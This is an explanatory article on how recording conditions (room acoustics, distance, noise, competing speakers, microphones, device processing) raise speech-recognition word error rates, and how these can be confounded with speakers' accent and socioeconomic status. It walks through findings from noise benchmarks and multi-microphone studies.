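# How recording conditions, devices and socioeconomic status affect speech recognition error

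## From the speaker's mouth to the transcript: where a recording can cause errors

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text for video captions, dictation and spoken requests to phones and smart speakers. Its error rate depends partly on the speaker and partly on the recording. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), lists "channel and noise" alongside accent among the main things that make one ASR task harder than another. Speech from a head-mounted microphone in a quiet room is easier to recognize than speech from a distant microphone on a busy street or in a car with the window open.

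Accent and recording quality may be correlated. People with less money may live in noisier places and own cheaper phones, and they may also speak varieties of a language that were rare in the software's training data. When one group of speakers gets worse transcripts than another, the remedy depends on how much of the gap comes from differences in speech and how much from differences in recordings. If speech is the cause, developers need more training data from that group, but if the recordings are the cause, adding the group's speech collected on good microphones in quiet rooms could leave much of the gap in place.

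### Counting the errors

The usual measure of ASR accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A person writes down exactly what the speaker said. A program then lines up the software's output with this reference and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other: S substituted words, D deleted words and I inserted words. With N the number of words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

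Suppose a speaker says "please call my sister after the clinic opens on Monday" and the software returns "please call my sister after clinic opened on a Monday". The software has dropped "the", replaced "opens" with "opened" and inserted "a". The word error rate (WER) is these three errors divided by the ten words spoken, or 30%.

WER is a crude measure. It counts every word error equally, so writing "Sunday" for "Monday" raises it as much as dropping "the". It can also exceed 100%, because there is no limit on how many extra words a system can insert. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) reports WERs of 117% and 137% on speech in heavy noise for the two smallest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available ASR model. In stretches with little or no speech, the models produced repeated phrases and made-up sentences. WER also depends on the scoring rules. *Robust Speech Recognition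 via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, reports that ignoring harmless differences of format, such as how a transcript splits contractions, cut WER on some datasets by up to half. WERs from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies scored the text in the same way.

### Room and distance

Speech leaves the mouth as rapid changes in air pressure. Vowels are relatively loud, while many consonants are faint and have most of their energy at high frequencies, roughly 2,000 to 8,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). The recording channel is everything that alters this sound before it becomes a stored file: the room, the distance to the microphone, the microphone, any automatic processing, the phone network if there is one, and the storage medium.

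Distance comes first. Speech weakens as it travels, while a fan or television beside the microphone stays as loud as before, so background sound takes up a larger share of a recording made from across the room. Engineers express the balance as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the other sound)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. In open air, each doubling of the distance cuts the power of the speech to a quarter, a loss of about 6 dB. Moving a phone from 25 centimetres to one metre from the mouth would then lower the SNR from 20 dB to about 8 dB. Indoors, reflections from the walls reduce this loss but cause another problem.

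Reverberation is sound that bounces off walls and other surfaces and reaches the microphone after the direct sound, smearing it. A few distinct early reflections arrive first, followed by a dense tail of indistinguishable echoes that weaken as their paths get longer. The tail can last hundreds of milliseconds, long enough for the echo of a loud vowel to cover the faint consonant after it. Furniture and sound-absorbing panels can shorten the tail considerably. In one office that Saini and colleagues used, a sound took about 0.9 seconds to fall by 60 dB when the brick walls were bare, 0.6 seconds once the room had furniture and 0.3 seconds with absorbing panels on the walls.

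Noise and reverberation are both hard to undo. The microphone captures only the sum of speech and noise, and many combinations of the two could produce the same recording. Software can estimate how much of the sound is noise when the noise is more predictable than a voice, as a steady hum is, but where the noise is much stronger than a consonant, the recording holds little information about that consonant. Removing reverberation would take a precise description of how the room responds to sound from the speaker's position. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) explains that this description is hard to obtain because it contains a very large number of values, which software must usually infer from the reverberant recording alone.

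Saini and colleagues measured the size of these effects. They kept 889 clean recordings of 15 people reading sentences aloud in an echo-free chamber, simulated how these would sound in 14 furnished rooms with one or two noise sources, and ran the results through ASR systems. Because the speech was the same in every condition, accent and wording cannot explain the differences in WER between conditions. The table gives the figures for the 15 leading systems.

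| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, dry speech | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Simulated room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Simulated room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Simulated room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

Errors rose ninefold with no change in the speakers, but the step from the first row to the second adds both reverberation and noise, so the increase combines their effects. Most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator, so it matters whether simulated rooms behave like real ones. In the one office where they could check, mean WER was 29.0% on recordings rendered from real acoustic measurements and 27.7% on simulated ones. These results are close, but they come from a single room. The test also gives little information about how often people talk to their devices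 at 0 dB.

### Microphone, processing and storage

A microphone turns air pressure into an electrical signal and adds some hiss. Small microphones respond weakly to low frequencies. To imitate consumer devices, Saini and colleagues filtered out sound below 70 Hz and added a constant low noise. A cheap or badly placed microphone can also overload. When the sound exceeds the largest value the device can register, the peaks of the wave are flattened and their original shape is lost.

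Many devices then alter the sound before any application receives it. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, note that operating systems often apply noise suppression or echo cancellation by default, and that engineers designed these steps for human listeners. To find out whether such cleaning helps ASR, they took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, added hospital noise and other sounds, and transcribed every file with and without a neural denoiser. They used four ASR models and ten conditions, including the untouched originals. The denoiser raised the error rate in all 40 combinations, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. Whisper's rate in hospital noise at 10 dB went from 8.8% to 25.8%. (These rates come from a variant of WER that forgives differences such as "5mg" for "five milligrams".)

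The experiment shows that a recording can sound cleaner to a person and still be harder for software to transcribe accurately. This is likely because a denoiser removes some of the speech along with the noise, and models trained on plenty of noisy audio handle noise better than missing speech. The researchers tested only one denoiser, and none of the processing built into phones or laptops. Their company also makes the best-scoring of the four models.

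Next, the device turns the continuous signal into numbers by sampling it, which means measuring it many thousands of times a second. Each cycle of a wave needs at least two measurements, so the highest frequency a recording can keep is half its sampling rate. Audio sampled at 16,000 Hz keeps frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Telephone speech is commonly sampled at 8,000 Hz, which keeps frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz and loses much of the range where consonants differ from one another.

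The device also rounds each measurement to a whole number, which is called quantization. With 16 bits per measurement it can choose among 65,536 levels, and with 8 bits among 256. A faint consonant that spans a couple of hundred levels at 16 bits may shrink to a single level at 8 bits, leaving silence in the file. Telephone systems reduce this damage by spacing the levels more finely for quiet sounds. Compression for transmission or storage discards more detail, and how much depends on the method. Older recordings may have passed through magnetic tape, which adds hiss, before they were digitized.

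These losses differ in how much they affect WER. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026) reports that, in tests on Indian languages, WER stayed stable at 10 to 12 bits and rose sharply at 8 bits and below. The compression method used in second-generation mobile networks consistently raised WER, while Opus, a modern alternative, barely did. Neural networks that fill in missing sound made degraded audio more pleasant to listen to but increased WER.

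### What the model receives

Most ASR models convert the stored wave into another form before processing it. Whisper, which many studies use, first converts any file to 16,000 samples a second and cuts it into 30-second segments. Its software takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and computes how much energy the slice contains at each frequency. It then groups the frequencies into 80 bands on the mel scale, which is modelled on human hearing, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's energy. The result, a log-mel spectrogram, is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Thirty seconds of sound, or 480,000 samples, become 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. Later versions use 128 bands (*DiCoW*, 2025).

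Each number in the grid is the energy in one band at one moment, whatever its source. A fan, an echo of the previous syllable and the consonant itself can all add energy to the same cell. Converting a file sampled at 8,000 Hz to 16,000 Hz produces the right number of samples but adds no sound above 4,000 Hz. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives the mel formula as mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700). By this formula, the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up about a quarter of the scale up to 8,000 Hz, so roughly a quarter of the grid's rows are close to empty.

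Once a recording has lost information about the words, no later step can restore it. A model can still get the words right by using the patterns of language in its training data. If noise covers the start of the last word in "she took the bus to work", the rest of the sentence makes "work" a likely guess. Radford and colleagues gave Whisper the preceding text during training, hoping it would learn to resolve unclear audio from context.

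*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found that because modern models tolerate noise and use context, their WER can be uninformative about the sound itself. If models guess best from context when the speaker's phrasing resembles the training text, the same noise could cause more errors for people whose grammar or vocabulary is rare in that text. The effects of a person's speech and of the recording on WER would then not simply add up.

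### Why the cause stays hidden

Socioeconomic status is a person's position in society, based on income, education and occupation. Researchers who lack these details often estimate it from the person's neighbourhood. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) point out that factors such as income and education affect speech data through background noise as well as through the way people talk. The recording channel may therefore be a confounder, a factor that affects the error rate and also differs between the groups being compared, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of group membership.

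Suppose all recordings contain the same number of words, and a system has a WER of 5% on quiet recordings and 25% on noisy ones, regardless of who is speaking.

| | Quiet recordings (WER 5%) | Noisy recordings (WER 25%) | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 9% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | 19% |

Group B's error rate is more than twice Group A's, although the system treats their speech identically. Conversely, if the group with the less familiar accent has better microphones, its average error rate will understate how badly the system handles its speech.

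Researchers cannot separate these possibilities using the averages alone. They also need to know which recordings were noisy, and that takes metadata, the information stored with a recording about how, where and by whom it was made. If the metadata doesn't describe the channel, researchers can't split a dataset by channel, even if it has labels that let them split it by ethnicity or income. They may still be able to estimate the noise from the audio, but they can rarely tell from the file which microphone or processing was used.

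*Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) raised this problem for a well-known collection of interviews with African Americans. Both the local variety of English and the recording equipment differ from place to place, so their effects on error are hard to separate. LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that is among the most used in ASR research, has a milder version of the problem. Jurafsky and Martin explain that its makers ran a speech recognizer on every reader, then put those with lower error rates in an easier portion called "clean" and the rest in a harder one called "other". The "clean" readers had better recordings and accents closer to US English, so a model's higher WER on "other" may reflect the accents, the recordings or both.

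## Tests with background noise and competing speech

Recordings in a collection like LibriSpeech differ in both accent and quality, and more careful scoring cannot fully separate the two effects. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding noise at a chosen level to a clean recording with a known transcript and running both versions through the same ASR system, so that only the noise differs.

### Adding noise at a set level

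A program first measures the average power of the speech, Pₛ, and of a clip of noise, Pₙ. It then multiplies the noise by

g = √(Pₛ / (Pₙ × 10^(SNR/10)))

and adds the result to the speech, sample by sample. Suppose the speech has four times the power of the noise clip. For an SNR of 10 dB the noise should have a tenth of the speech's power, so the program multiplies it by about 0.63. For 0 dB the multiplier is 2.

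Researchers repeat the test at several signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) and plot word error rate (WER) against SNR. The curve usually stays almost flat while the noise is weak, climbs steeply once the noise starts to cover consonants, and levels off when the system gets few words right. Two systems can therefore score the same at 20 dB and very differently at 5 dB, so a test at a single level may miss the difference.

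Adding noise to clean recordings has some known weaknesses. The signal-to-noise ratio is an average over the whole file, so a slammed door and a constant hum can have the same value. People raise their voices and change their pronunciation when a room is loud, and speech recorded in a quiet studio lacks those changes. The added noise also has no reflections unless the researchers simulate a room.

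### How well systems tolerate noise

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest tests of this kind. It degrades speech in 114 ways, using English audiobooks from LibriSpeech, recordings of TED talks and Spanish audiobooks. Its environmental noise comes from four collections of real sounds. The main text gives noise levels from 40 dB down to 10 dB, but the appendix lists 30 dB down to 0 dB, so the range is unclear.

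They also tested models on two sets of recordings from real gatherings, without adding any sound. AMI contains recordings of meetings. CHiME-6 contains recordings of dinner parties and belongs to the CHiME challenges, a long-running series of competitions on recognizing speech in everyday settings. In both sets, the speakers wore lapel microphones and another microphone stood farther away in the room.

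Shah and colleagues score robustness by taking the rise in WER over clean speech and dividing it by an estimate of how much worse the audio sounds, so that errors on mildly degraded audio count for more. The scores in the table are not percentage points, but lower is better. Whisper large-v2 was OpenAI's largest model when it was released. Nvidia's Canary once led a widely used public ranking of ASR models. Wav2vec 2.0 large is an older model trained on 960 hours of speech, compared with 680,000 hours for Whisper.

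| Test | Whisper large-v2 | Canary | Wav2vec 2.0 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WER on clean LibriSpeech* | *3.9%* | *1.7%* | *3.0%* |
| LibriSpeech with environmental noise | 2.0 | 3.0 | 14.4 |
| LibriSpeech with echo and reverberation | 3.0 | 9.3 | 21.8 |
| AMI meetings, lapel microphone | 15.9 | 13.9 | 30.8 |
| AMI meetings, room microphone | 29.3 | 31.7 | 59.6 |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties, lapel microphone | 21.6 | 28.8 | 61.7 |
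| CHiME-6 dinner parties, room microphone | 48.6 | 55.6 | 86.9 |

Accuracy on clean speech poorly predicted accuracy in noise. Wav2vec 2.0 beat Whisper on clean audiobooks, but its score for environmental noise was seven times worse. Canary had the lowest WER of the three on clean speech, but its accuracy fell far more than Whisper's when the researchers added echo and reverberation. Among the English models, larger ones tended to be more robust, but the hours of training data made little difference.

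Adding noise to an audiobook raised the two stronger models' error rates far less than switching to a real gathering did. Gatherings differ from audiobooks in more than noise, since people interrupt each other, mumble and leave sentences unfinished. But the lapel and room microphones recorded the same people saying the same words, and at the dinner parties Whisper's error rate was more than twice as high on the room microphone. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the recording, though these figures don't separate the effects of distance, room echo and other people's voices.

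All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In August 2026, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI tested 11 widely used open models, including more recent ones from Nvidia, Cohere and IBM. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, they added random noise, which sounds like a steady hiss, to speeches from the European Parliament. At 10 dB it had little effect on overall WER. Strong reverberation still raised WER for some models, which fits the steep rise in errors that Saini and colleagues found in simulated rooms. Current systems cope well with a moderate hiss behind a clear voice, but much less well with louder noise in an echoing room.

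The main finding of Lebryk and colleagues is a reason for caution about all tests that add noise to public recordings. Errors affect roughly 3% of the words in the parliamentary test set's reference transcripts. The six models with the best WER on this set reproduced between 18% and 30% of these errors, even though the audio contradicted them, apparently because the models had become tuned to the test set. The researchers also silenced individual numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, the top models still produced about 40% of the missing numbers, and several models recovered slightly more of them on the public test sets than on newly collected recordings of the same kind. If a model can supply a silenced word because it is tuned to the recordings, it may also supply words that noise has covered. Its score on noisy LibriSpeech would then overstate how well it recognizes unfamiliar speakers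 in noisy places.

Noise can distort the results in the other direction too. One of Nvidia's models reproduced 22% of the faulty reference words on the original audio but 3% after the researchers added noise. Since about 3% of all reference words are faulty, this change would raise the model's measured WER by roughly half a percentage point, even though its transcripts had become more faithful to the audio. A small increase in WER under noise is therefore hard to interpret on this test set.

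Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume built *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which tests speech recognition separately on accents, emotional speech, background audio (music, traffic, crowd chatter) and conversations with overlapping talkers. They report that these conditions expose failures that established tests on clean speech miss.

### Why other people's speech is harder

A speech recognition model can learn to discount a steady hiss because its energy barely changes from one moment to the next. Another person's speech is harder to discount because it has energy in the same frequency bands as the speaker's, rises and falls at the same pace and forms plausible sentences. The system therefore needs some clue to which voice it should transcribe, such as loudness, direction or a sample of the speaker's voice.

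Competing speech, meaning other people's speech that the microphone picks up, can cause errors in two ways. It can cover the speaker's words, as any noise can, or the system can transcribe it, in which case every transcribed word counts as an insertion. How much it covers depends on how loud the other voice is, but the system can transcribe even a quiet voice if the recording captures it clearly.

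An experiment with Meta's smart glasses, which should transcribe the wearer and ignore bystanders, shows how large the second effect can be. In *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated how LibriSpeech would sound through the glasses' five microphones and added a second reader as the bystander, 10 to 25 dB quieter than the wearer. A model trained on the wearer's speech alone had a WER of 10.23% when only the wearer spoke and 68.92% with a bystander. They then played recordings through a mannequin head wearing real glasses, with loudspeakers standing in for bystanders at 72 positions. In this test, bystander speech raised the WER from 6.30% to 27.31%.

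WER was highest when the two people took turns. On the easier half of the simulated test, it was 88.62% when the voices did not overlap and 46.07% when they overlapped by half. Without overlap, the bystander cannot drown out any of the wearer's words, so nearly all the added errors must come from the bystander's words entering the transcript. When both talked at once, the model probably followed the louder voice and left out more of the bystander's words.

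In the test by Lebryk and colleagues, a hiss only 10 dB below the speech had little effect. In this experiment, a competing voice at least 10 dB below the speech raised WER almost sevenfold. The contrast is not a fair measure of how much harder competing speech is than hiss, because the two experiments used different models, and the one here was small and had not been trained on recordings with a second speaker. It does show that SNR alone is a poor summary of a recording. Whether transcribing the bystander's words counts as an error depends on the task, since a transcript for meeting minutes should include everyone's words.

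In an older study, *Meeting Transcription Using Virtual Microphone Arrays*, Yoshioka, Chen and colleagues (2019) recorded five ordinary work meetings at Microsoft, each with three to eleven people. More than one person was talking during about 10% of the speech. Their system did not try to separate voices, and they estimated that its WER could not fall below about 10% as a result. For example, if people talk for 60 minutes of a meeting, and two people talk at once for six of those minutes, they produce 66 minutes of speech. A system that transcribes one voice at a time can capture at most 60 of them, so it misses at least 9% of the speech however well it recognizes words.

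The system's WER was 27.0% with one device in the room and 14.4% with a headset microphone on each person, because each headset picked up mainly its wearer. When Yoshioka and colleagues scored only the segments without overlapping speech, WER was 20.6% for the single device and 13.2% for the headsets. Overlap therefore explains part of the gap, and distance and the room probably explain much of the rest. The overlap-free segments held only 42% of the words, because short overlaps were spread across so many segments.

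Systems that separate speakers have since removed this error floor in principle. But the same difficulty arises whenever a phone or smart speaker records in a living room with the television on, and a television can easily be louder than the bystanders in Meta's tests.

### Removing the noise or training on it

The denoiser that Chondhekar and colleagues used to clean audio before recognition only added errors. Extra microphones have worked better. Beamforming software combines the signals from several microphones so that sound from one direction adds up and sound from other directions partly cancels. In the Microsoft meetings, beamforming with seven microphones reduced WER from 27.0% to 24.8%, and combining the transcripts from the different signals reduced it to 22.3%. Extra microphones probably help more because they supply new information about where each sound came from, whereas a denoiser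 has only the one mixed signal.

Training on noisy speech reduces errors more, at least against a bystander. Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on mixtures of wearer and bystander speech, still using the beamformer alone. WER with a bystander fell from 68.92% to 11.79% in the simulation and from 27.31% to 7.36% on the mannequin recordings, but WER on the wearer alone rose from 10.23% to 11.68% in the simulation. Adding the signal from the microphone nearest the mouth and a small model that detects who is talking removed this loss of accuracy on the mannequin recordings, where WER was about 6.3% with or without a bystander.

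These results depend on the wearer being close to the microphones and always louder than the bystander. A phone on a table lacks this advantage, so the developer of its ASR system must have anticipated the kind of interference around it. Developers can train on varied noise more easily if they have varied recordings, which is one reason Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues caution against careless cleaning of datasets. Poorer households may live with more noise, so discarding noisy recordings may also remove many of the poorer speakers.

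### Whether noise widens the gap between groups

So far the noise has affected everyone equally. If it raises error rates more for some groups than others, the gap between those groups in noisy recordings reflects both their speech and the recording conditions.

Whether noise widens the gap between groups depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose noise raises Group A's WER from 5% to 10% and Group B's from 10% to 18%. The gap grows from five points to eight, but the ratio of Group B's rate to Group A's falls from 2 to 1.8. The difference in points is usually closer to what users experience, because it counts the additional wrong words they have to correct.

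Shah and colleagues used the ratio to compare women and men. Average error rates across models were higher for women on the English and Spanish audiobooks, and higher for men on TED talks, the AMI meetings and Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The TED test set contains six women and ten men, and the AMI set eight of each, so a few unusual voices or badly placed microphones could determine which sex had the higher error rate. A ratio measured in noise also shows little about the effect of noise unless it is compared with the ratio in quiet. These figures give no good reason to think that noise consistently raises error rates more for one sex.

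Their comparison between languages is more suggestive. On clean speech, Canary was more accurate in Spanish than in English, with a WER of 3.2% against 6.0%. Yet it scored worse on environmental noise in Spanish, at 17.4 against 4.4 in English. The largest Whisper model showed the same pattern, with scores of 12.3 and 3.1. One explanation is that these models were trained on more English and so predict words better from context when noise covers them. But the two languages were tested with different speakers and recordings, and the English tests included talks as well as audiobooks, so the results only weakly support expecting the same effect with rare dialects.

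The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in *BiasHacker* (Walker, McClaran and colleagues, 2022), which Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite. The researchers played one spoken command to a Google Home Mini and an Amazon Echo Dot in 22 synthetic voices, male and female, with American, Australian, British, German and Korean accents. In a quiet room, both devices recognized every voice every time. The researchers then played chatter, a mixture of speech, music and hiss, over the command.

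| Chatter compared with the command | Google device | Amazon device |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB quieter | No failures | No failures |
| 10 dB quieter | Failures only for non-American accents | Failures only for female voices |
| Equally loud | Every command failed | Every command failed |

A test only in quiet or only in very loud chatter would have found no difference between groups on either device. The differences appeared only at the middle noise level, which was loud enough to cause some errors but not so loud that everything failed. This is expected from the shape of the WER curve. If one group's WER starts to climb at a slightly higher SNR than another's, the two groups will have similar WERs in quiet and in very loud noise, but very different WERs in between.

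On the Amazon device, American voices were the easiest to disrupt, the opposite of the pattern on Google's. The experiment used only one command and four to six synthetic voices per accent, so it cannot establish which groups noise affects more in general. It is better evidence that noise can reveal a gap that a quiet test misses, and that the gap may differ between products.

Noise may also affect groups differently before recognition begins, when a conversational system works out who is speaking and when a turn has ended. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue that systems base these decisions on typical adult conversation. These systems cut off people who pause for longer, and may merge or drop the speech of children and overlapping talkers. They can then miss words they would otherwise have recognized correctly. Lin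 and colleagues expect these errors to fall repeatedly on the same groups. A crowded home would give a system more chances to make them.

Larger benchmarks do not yet show how accent and noise combine, because they usually vary only one at a time. Ayllon and colleagues treat them as separate dimensions. For their test of accented speech, Shah and colleagues used only the 640 Common Voice recordings that an automatic measure rated as clean. This sensibly avoided mistaking the effect of poor recordings for an effect of accent, but the results do not show how accurately the same speakers would be recognized with a fan or a television running.

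## The same speech recorded on different microphones

The noise tests varied the sound reaching the microphone but not the microphone itself. To measure the device's effect, researchers can play one recording through a loudspeaker and capture it on several microphones at once. Any difference in word error rate (WER) must then come from the devices or their positions.

### Replaying audiobooks to several microphones

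In *Mic2Mic*, Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020) replayed 5.4 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks without background noise and recorded them on three microphones for small computers such as the Raspberry Pi. The Matrix Voice and the ReSpeaker each have seven capsules (the parts that turn air pressure into a signal) and software that combines the signals into one. The third is a plain USB microphone with a single capsule. The researchers then transcribed the recordings with DeepSpeech2, an ASR model with an advertised WER of 6.5% on the original files.

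| Microphone | Price | Capsules | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSpeaker | $80 | 7 | 23.49% |
| USB microphone | $5 | 1 | 26.10% |
| Matrix Voice | $55 | 7 | 41.13% |

The rise from 6.5% to more than 23% includes the effects of replaying the speech, so it overstates the effect of the microphones. The gap of almost 18 points between the ReSpeaker and the Matrix Voice is better evidence, because both recorded the same replay. The Matrix Voice captured little energy at high frequencies, either because its capsules respond weakly there or because its software filters those frequencies out.

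*Libri-Adapt* (Mathur, Kawsar and colleagues, 2020) added a PlayStation Eye camera, a Google Nexus 6 phone and a Shure MV5, a better microphone that served as the reference. All six devices recorded one loudspeaker from 15 centimetres away in a quiet room. This time the researchers trained DeepSpeech2 further on about 100 hours of replayed speech from one microphone and tested it on all six, then repeated this for each of the other microphones.

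| Tested on | Trained on the same microphone | Trained on the Shure | Trained on the Matrix Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shure | 10.19% | 10.19% | 12.58% |
| PlayStation Eye | 11.39% | 16.16% | 14.01% |
| USB microphone | 11.40% | 14.41% | 13.30% |
| Nexus 6 phone | 12.27% | 12.73% | 13.09% |
| ReSpeaker | 12.66% | 16.09% | 16.06% |
| Matrix Voice | 13.05% | 24.95% | 13.05% |

When the model was trained and tested on the same microphone, results for the six devices were less than three points apart. The Matrix Voice recordings therefore still held most of the information about the words. They sounded different from the speech the model had originally learned from, and training on similar recordings removed most of the penalty.

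Accent and noise raised WER more than any change of microphone in this dataset. On quiet ReSpeaker recordings, a model trained on US English had a WER of 11.4% on US English and 29.5% on Indian English, although the Indian English voices were synthetic. With the USB microphone, adding rain at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB raised WER from 11.70% to 30.32%. Changing the microphone added at most six percentage points, except when the model was tested on the Matrix Voice.

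Another test changed the accent, background noise and microphone together. A model trained on US English, recorded in quiet on the ReSpeaker, had a WER of 12.86% on similar speech and 42.68% on Indian-accented speech in rain, recorded on the PlayStation Eye. That increase is smaller than the sum of the separate increases for accent and rain, but those were measured on two different microphones, so the figures do not show how the effects combine.

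Replayed speech carries distortions that partly cancel out when microphones are compared. The loudspeaker colours the sound, so the researchers chose one with a fairly even frequency response, and they point out that any remaining colouring is common to all the microphones. The audiobook reader's own microphone and room also affect the sound, so every test recording has passed through two recording channels.

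The room where the speech is replayed also adds echoes. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), adding reverberation to LibriSpeech raised WER by 2.31 to 15.50 points across five Whisper models, with the smallest increase in the largest model. The room probably mattered less in Libri-Adapt, because at 15 centimetres the direct sound is much stronger than the echoes. But placing every microphone at the same short distance also removes a difference that matters in daily life, since people hold a phone near the mouth and sit well back from a webcam.

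### How microphones differ

A microphone's frequency response is how strongly it registers each frequency. Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024), in *POLIPHONE*, measured it for 20 smartphones from ten brands. In an echo-free chamber, they played a tone that rose from 20 to 20,000 Hz and recorded it with each phone from about three metres away.

The phones differed a great deal. The iPhone 12 mini responded almost evenly across frequencies, while the Huawei P30 and the ROG Phone 5 amplified the frequencies typical of speech, perhaps to make up for cheap microphone hardware. The Xiaomi 12 and 12 Pro removed everything above 8,000 Hz, but the Xiaomi 12X did not. When the researchers played speech with a faint hiss behind it, the Moto G9 Power recorded complete silence whenever nobody was speaking. It probably runs software that keeps only what it detects as speech, which could also cut off a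 faint consonant at the start of a word.

Some of these differences cannot affect ASR. Whisper, for example, ignores everything above 8,000 Hz, including the frequencies that the two Xiaomi phones removed. But recordings from different phones also differ below 8,000 Hz. Salvi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which phone made a recording. It was almost perfect with the full range of frequencies, and still up to 92% accurate after the recordings were converted to the 16,000 samples a second that Whisper uses.

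Such traces need not cause errors. *Fingerprinting Smart Devices Through Embedded Acoustic Components* (2014) distinguished 15 handsets of a single Motorola model by their recordings of speech, with a score of 98.8%, yet phones of the same model are unlikely to produce very different transcripts.

Salvi and colleagues did not test ASR. Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, applied the 20 measured responses to recordings of people with and without voice disorders, then had a model classify the speakers. The model's score fell by 2.68 points on average and by 12.53 points for the worst phone, the Moto G9. The researchers attribute the Moto G9's drop to a weak response between 500 and 2,000 Hz, although Salvi and colleagues had described this phone's response as almost flat. The phone's speech-detecting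 software may have disturbed the measurement. Detecting a disorder depends more on the quality of the voice than on the words, so these figures do not apply to WER. They do suggest that only a few phones differ enough to cause a large drop in performance.

A microphone's own hiss covers more of the speech as the speaker moves away. The effect of distance is hard to separate from that of the device, because devices meant for distant use are usually of a different kind. *LOTUSDIS* (Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues, 2025) recorded three-person conversations in Thai on nine microphones at once, from 12 centimetres to 10 metres away. A Thai version of Whisper trained on recordings from all these distances had a WER of 20.40% on a microphone near the mouth, 26.42% on a tabletop device at two metres, 58.15% on a Bluetooth speakerphone at three metres and 64.04% on another at ten.

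WER more than doubled between two and three metres, where the kind of device changed, but rose by only six points over the next seven metres. Distance alone does not easily explain this pattern. The speakerphones' processing or wireless connection may have caused much of the jump.

Devices also set their own recording level. Automatic gain control raises the level for quiet sound and lowers it for loud sound. Too high a level overloads the device, which is called clipping. In *Back to Basics* (2026), simulated clipping raised the WER of Nova 2, a commercial ASR model, from 6.0% to 60.4% on English sentences. The size of the increase depends on how severely the researchers clipped the audio, so the result shows what a badly set level can do but doesn't estimate the usual effect of phones.

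A buyer can learn little from the number of capsules in a device without considering its software. The Matrix Voice and the ReSpeaker both have seven, yet one had nearly twice the WER of the other. Cleaning software made recognition worse when Chondhekar and colleagues added noise to medical conversations, and it can do the same in real rooms. When Tipaksorn and colleagues applied a standard method for removing reverberation before recognition, WER rose from 21.59% to 35.92% on the near microphones and from 49.54% to 56.12% on the distant ones, where the method should have helped most.

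### People talking to several devices at once

DeepSpeech2 is now obsolete, and newer models handle poor sound much better. *MUSCAT* (Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more current test with live speakers. The researchers recorded six conversations about scientific papers. In each, one person spoke English and the other spoke German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. A Meeting Owl 3 (a commercial video-conferencing system) and a ReSpeaker on a Raspberry Pi stood near the middle, about equally far from both people. After the researchers manually split the recordings into single-language segments, Whisper's WER was 12.98% on the Owl and 18.65% on the ReSpeaker.

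A gap of more than five points between similarly placed devices suggests that the microphone still matters, even with better models. But the dataset contains only about 65 minutes of speech from 11 people. One English speaker, who produced about 15% of the words, accounts for nearly half of the overall gap, with a WER of 21.21% on the Owl and 39.06% on the ReSpeaker. The ReSpeaker was slightly better for the Vietnamese speaker.

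The gap also disappeared when software split the recordings into segments. WER was 22.78% on the Owl and 21.89% on the ReSpeaker with one program, and 31.16% and 28.16% with another. Segments cut by software often contained both languages, and Whisper then translated some of the speech or left it out, which caused more errors than the microphone did. A conversation in one language would not have this problem, so the figures for hand-cut segments may be closer to ordinary use.

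The ranking of devices is steadier in a much larger collection. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation*, used about 183 hours of Hakka, a Chinese language, recorded simultaneously on eight devices. They trained the small version of Whisper on one device's recordings at a time and measured the character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters. When they trained it on recordings from a studio-type condenser microphone, the rate was 1.64% on that microphone, 2.32% on an iPhone, 2.54% on an Android phone and 4.40% on a webcam.

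The webcam had the highest error rate whichever device supplied the training data. Huang and colleagues conclude that the sound a device produces matters more than any mismatch with the training data. Training on the webcam's own recordings still cut its error rate from 4.40% to 2.32%, so mismatch matters too.

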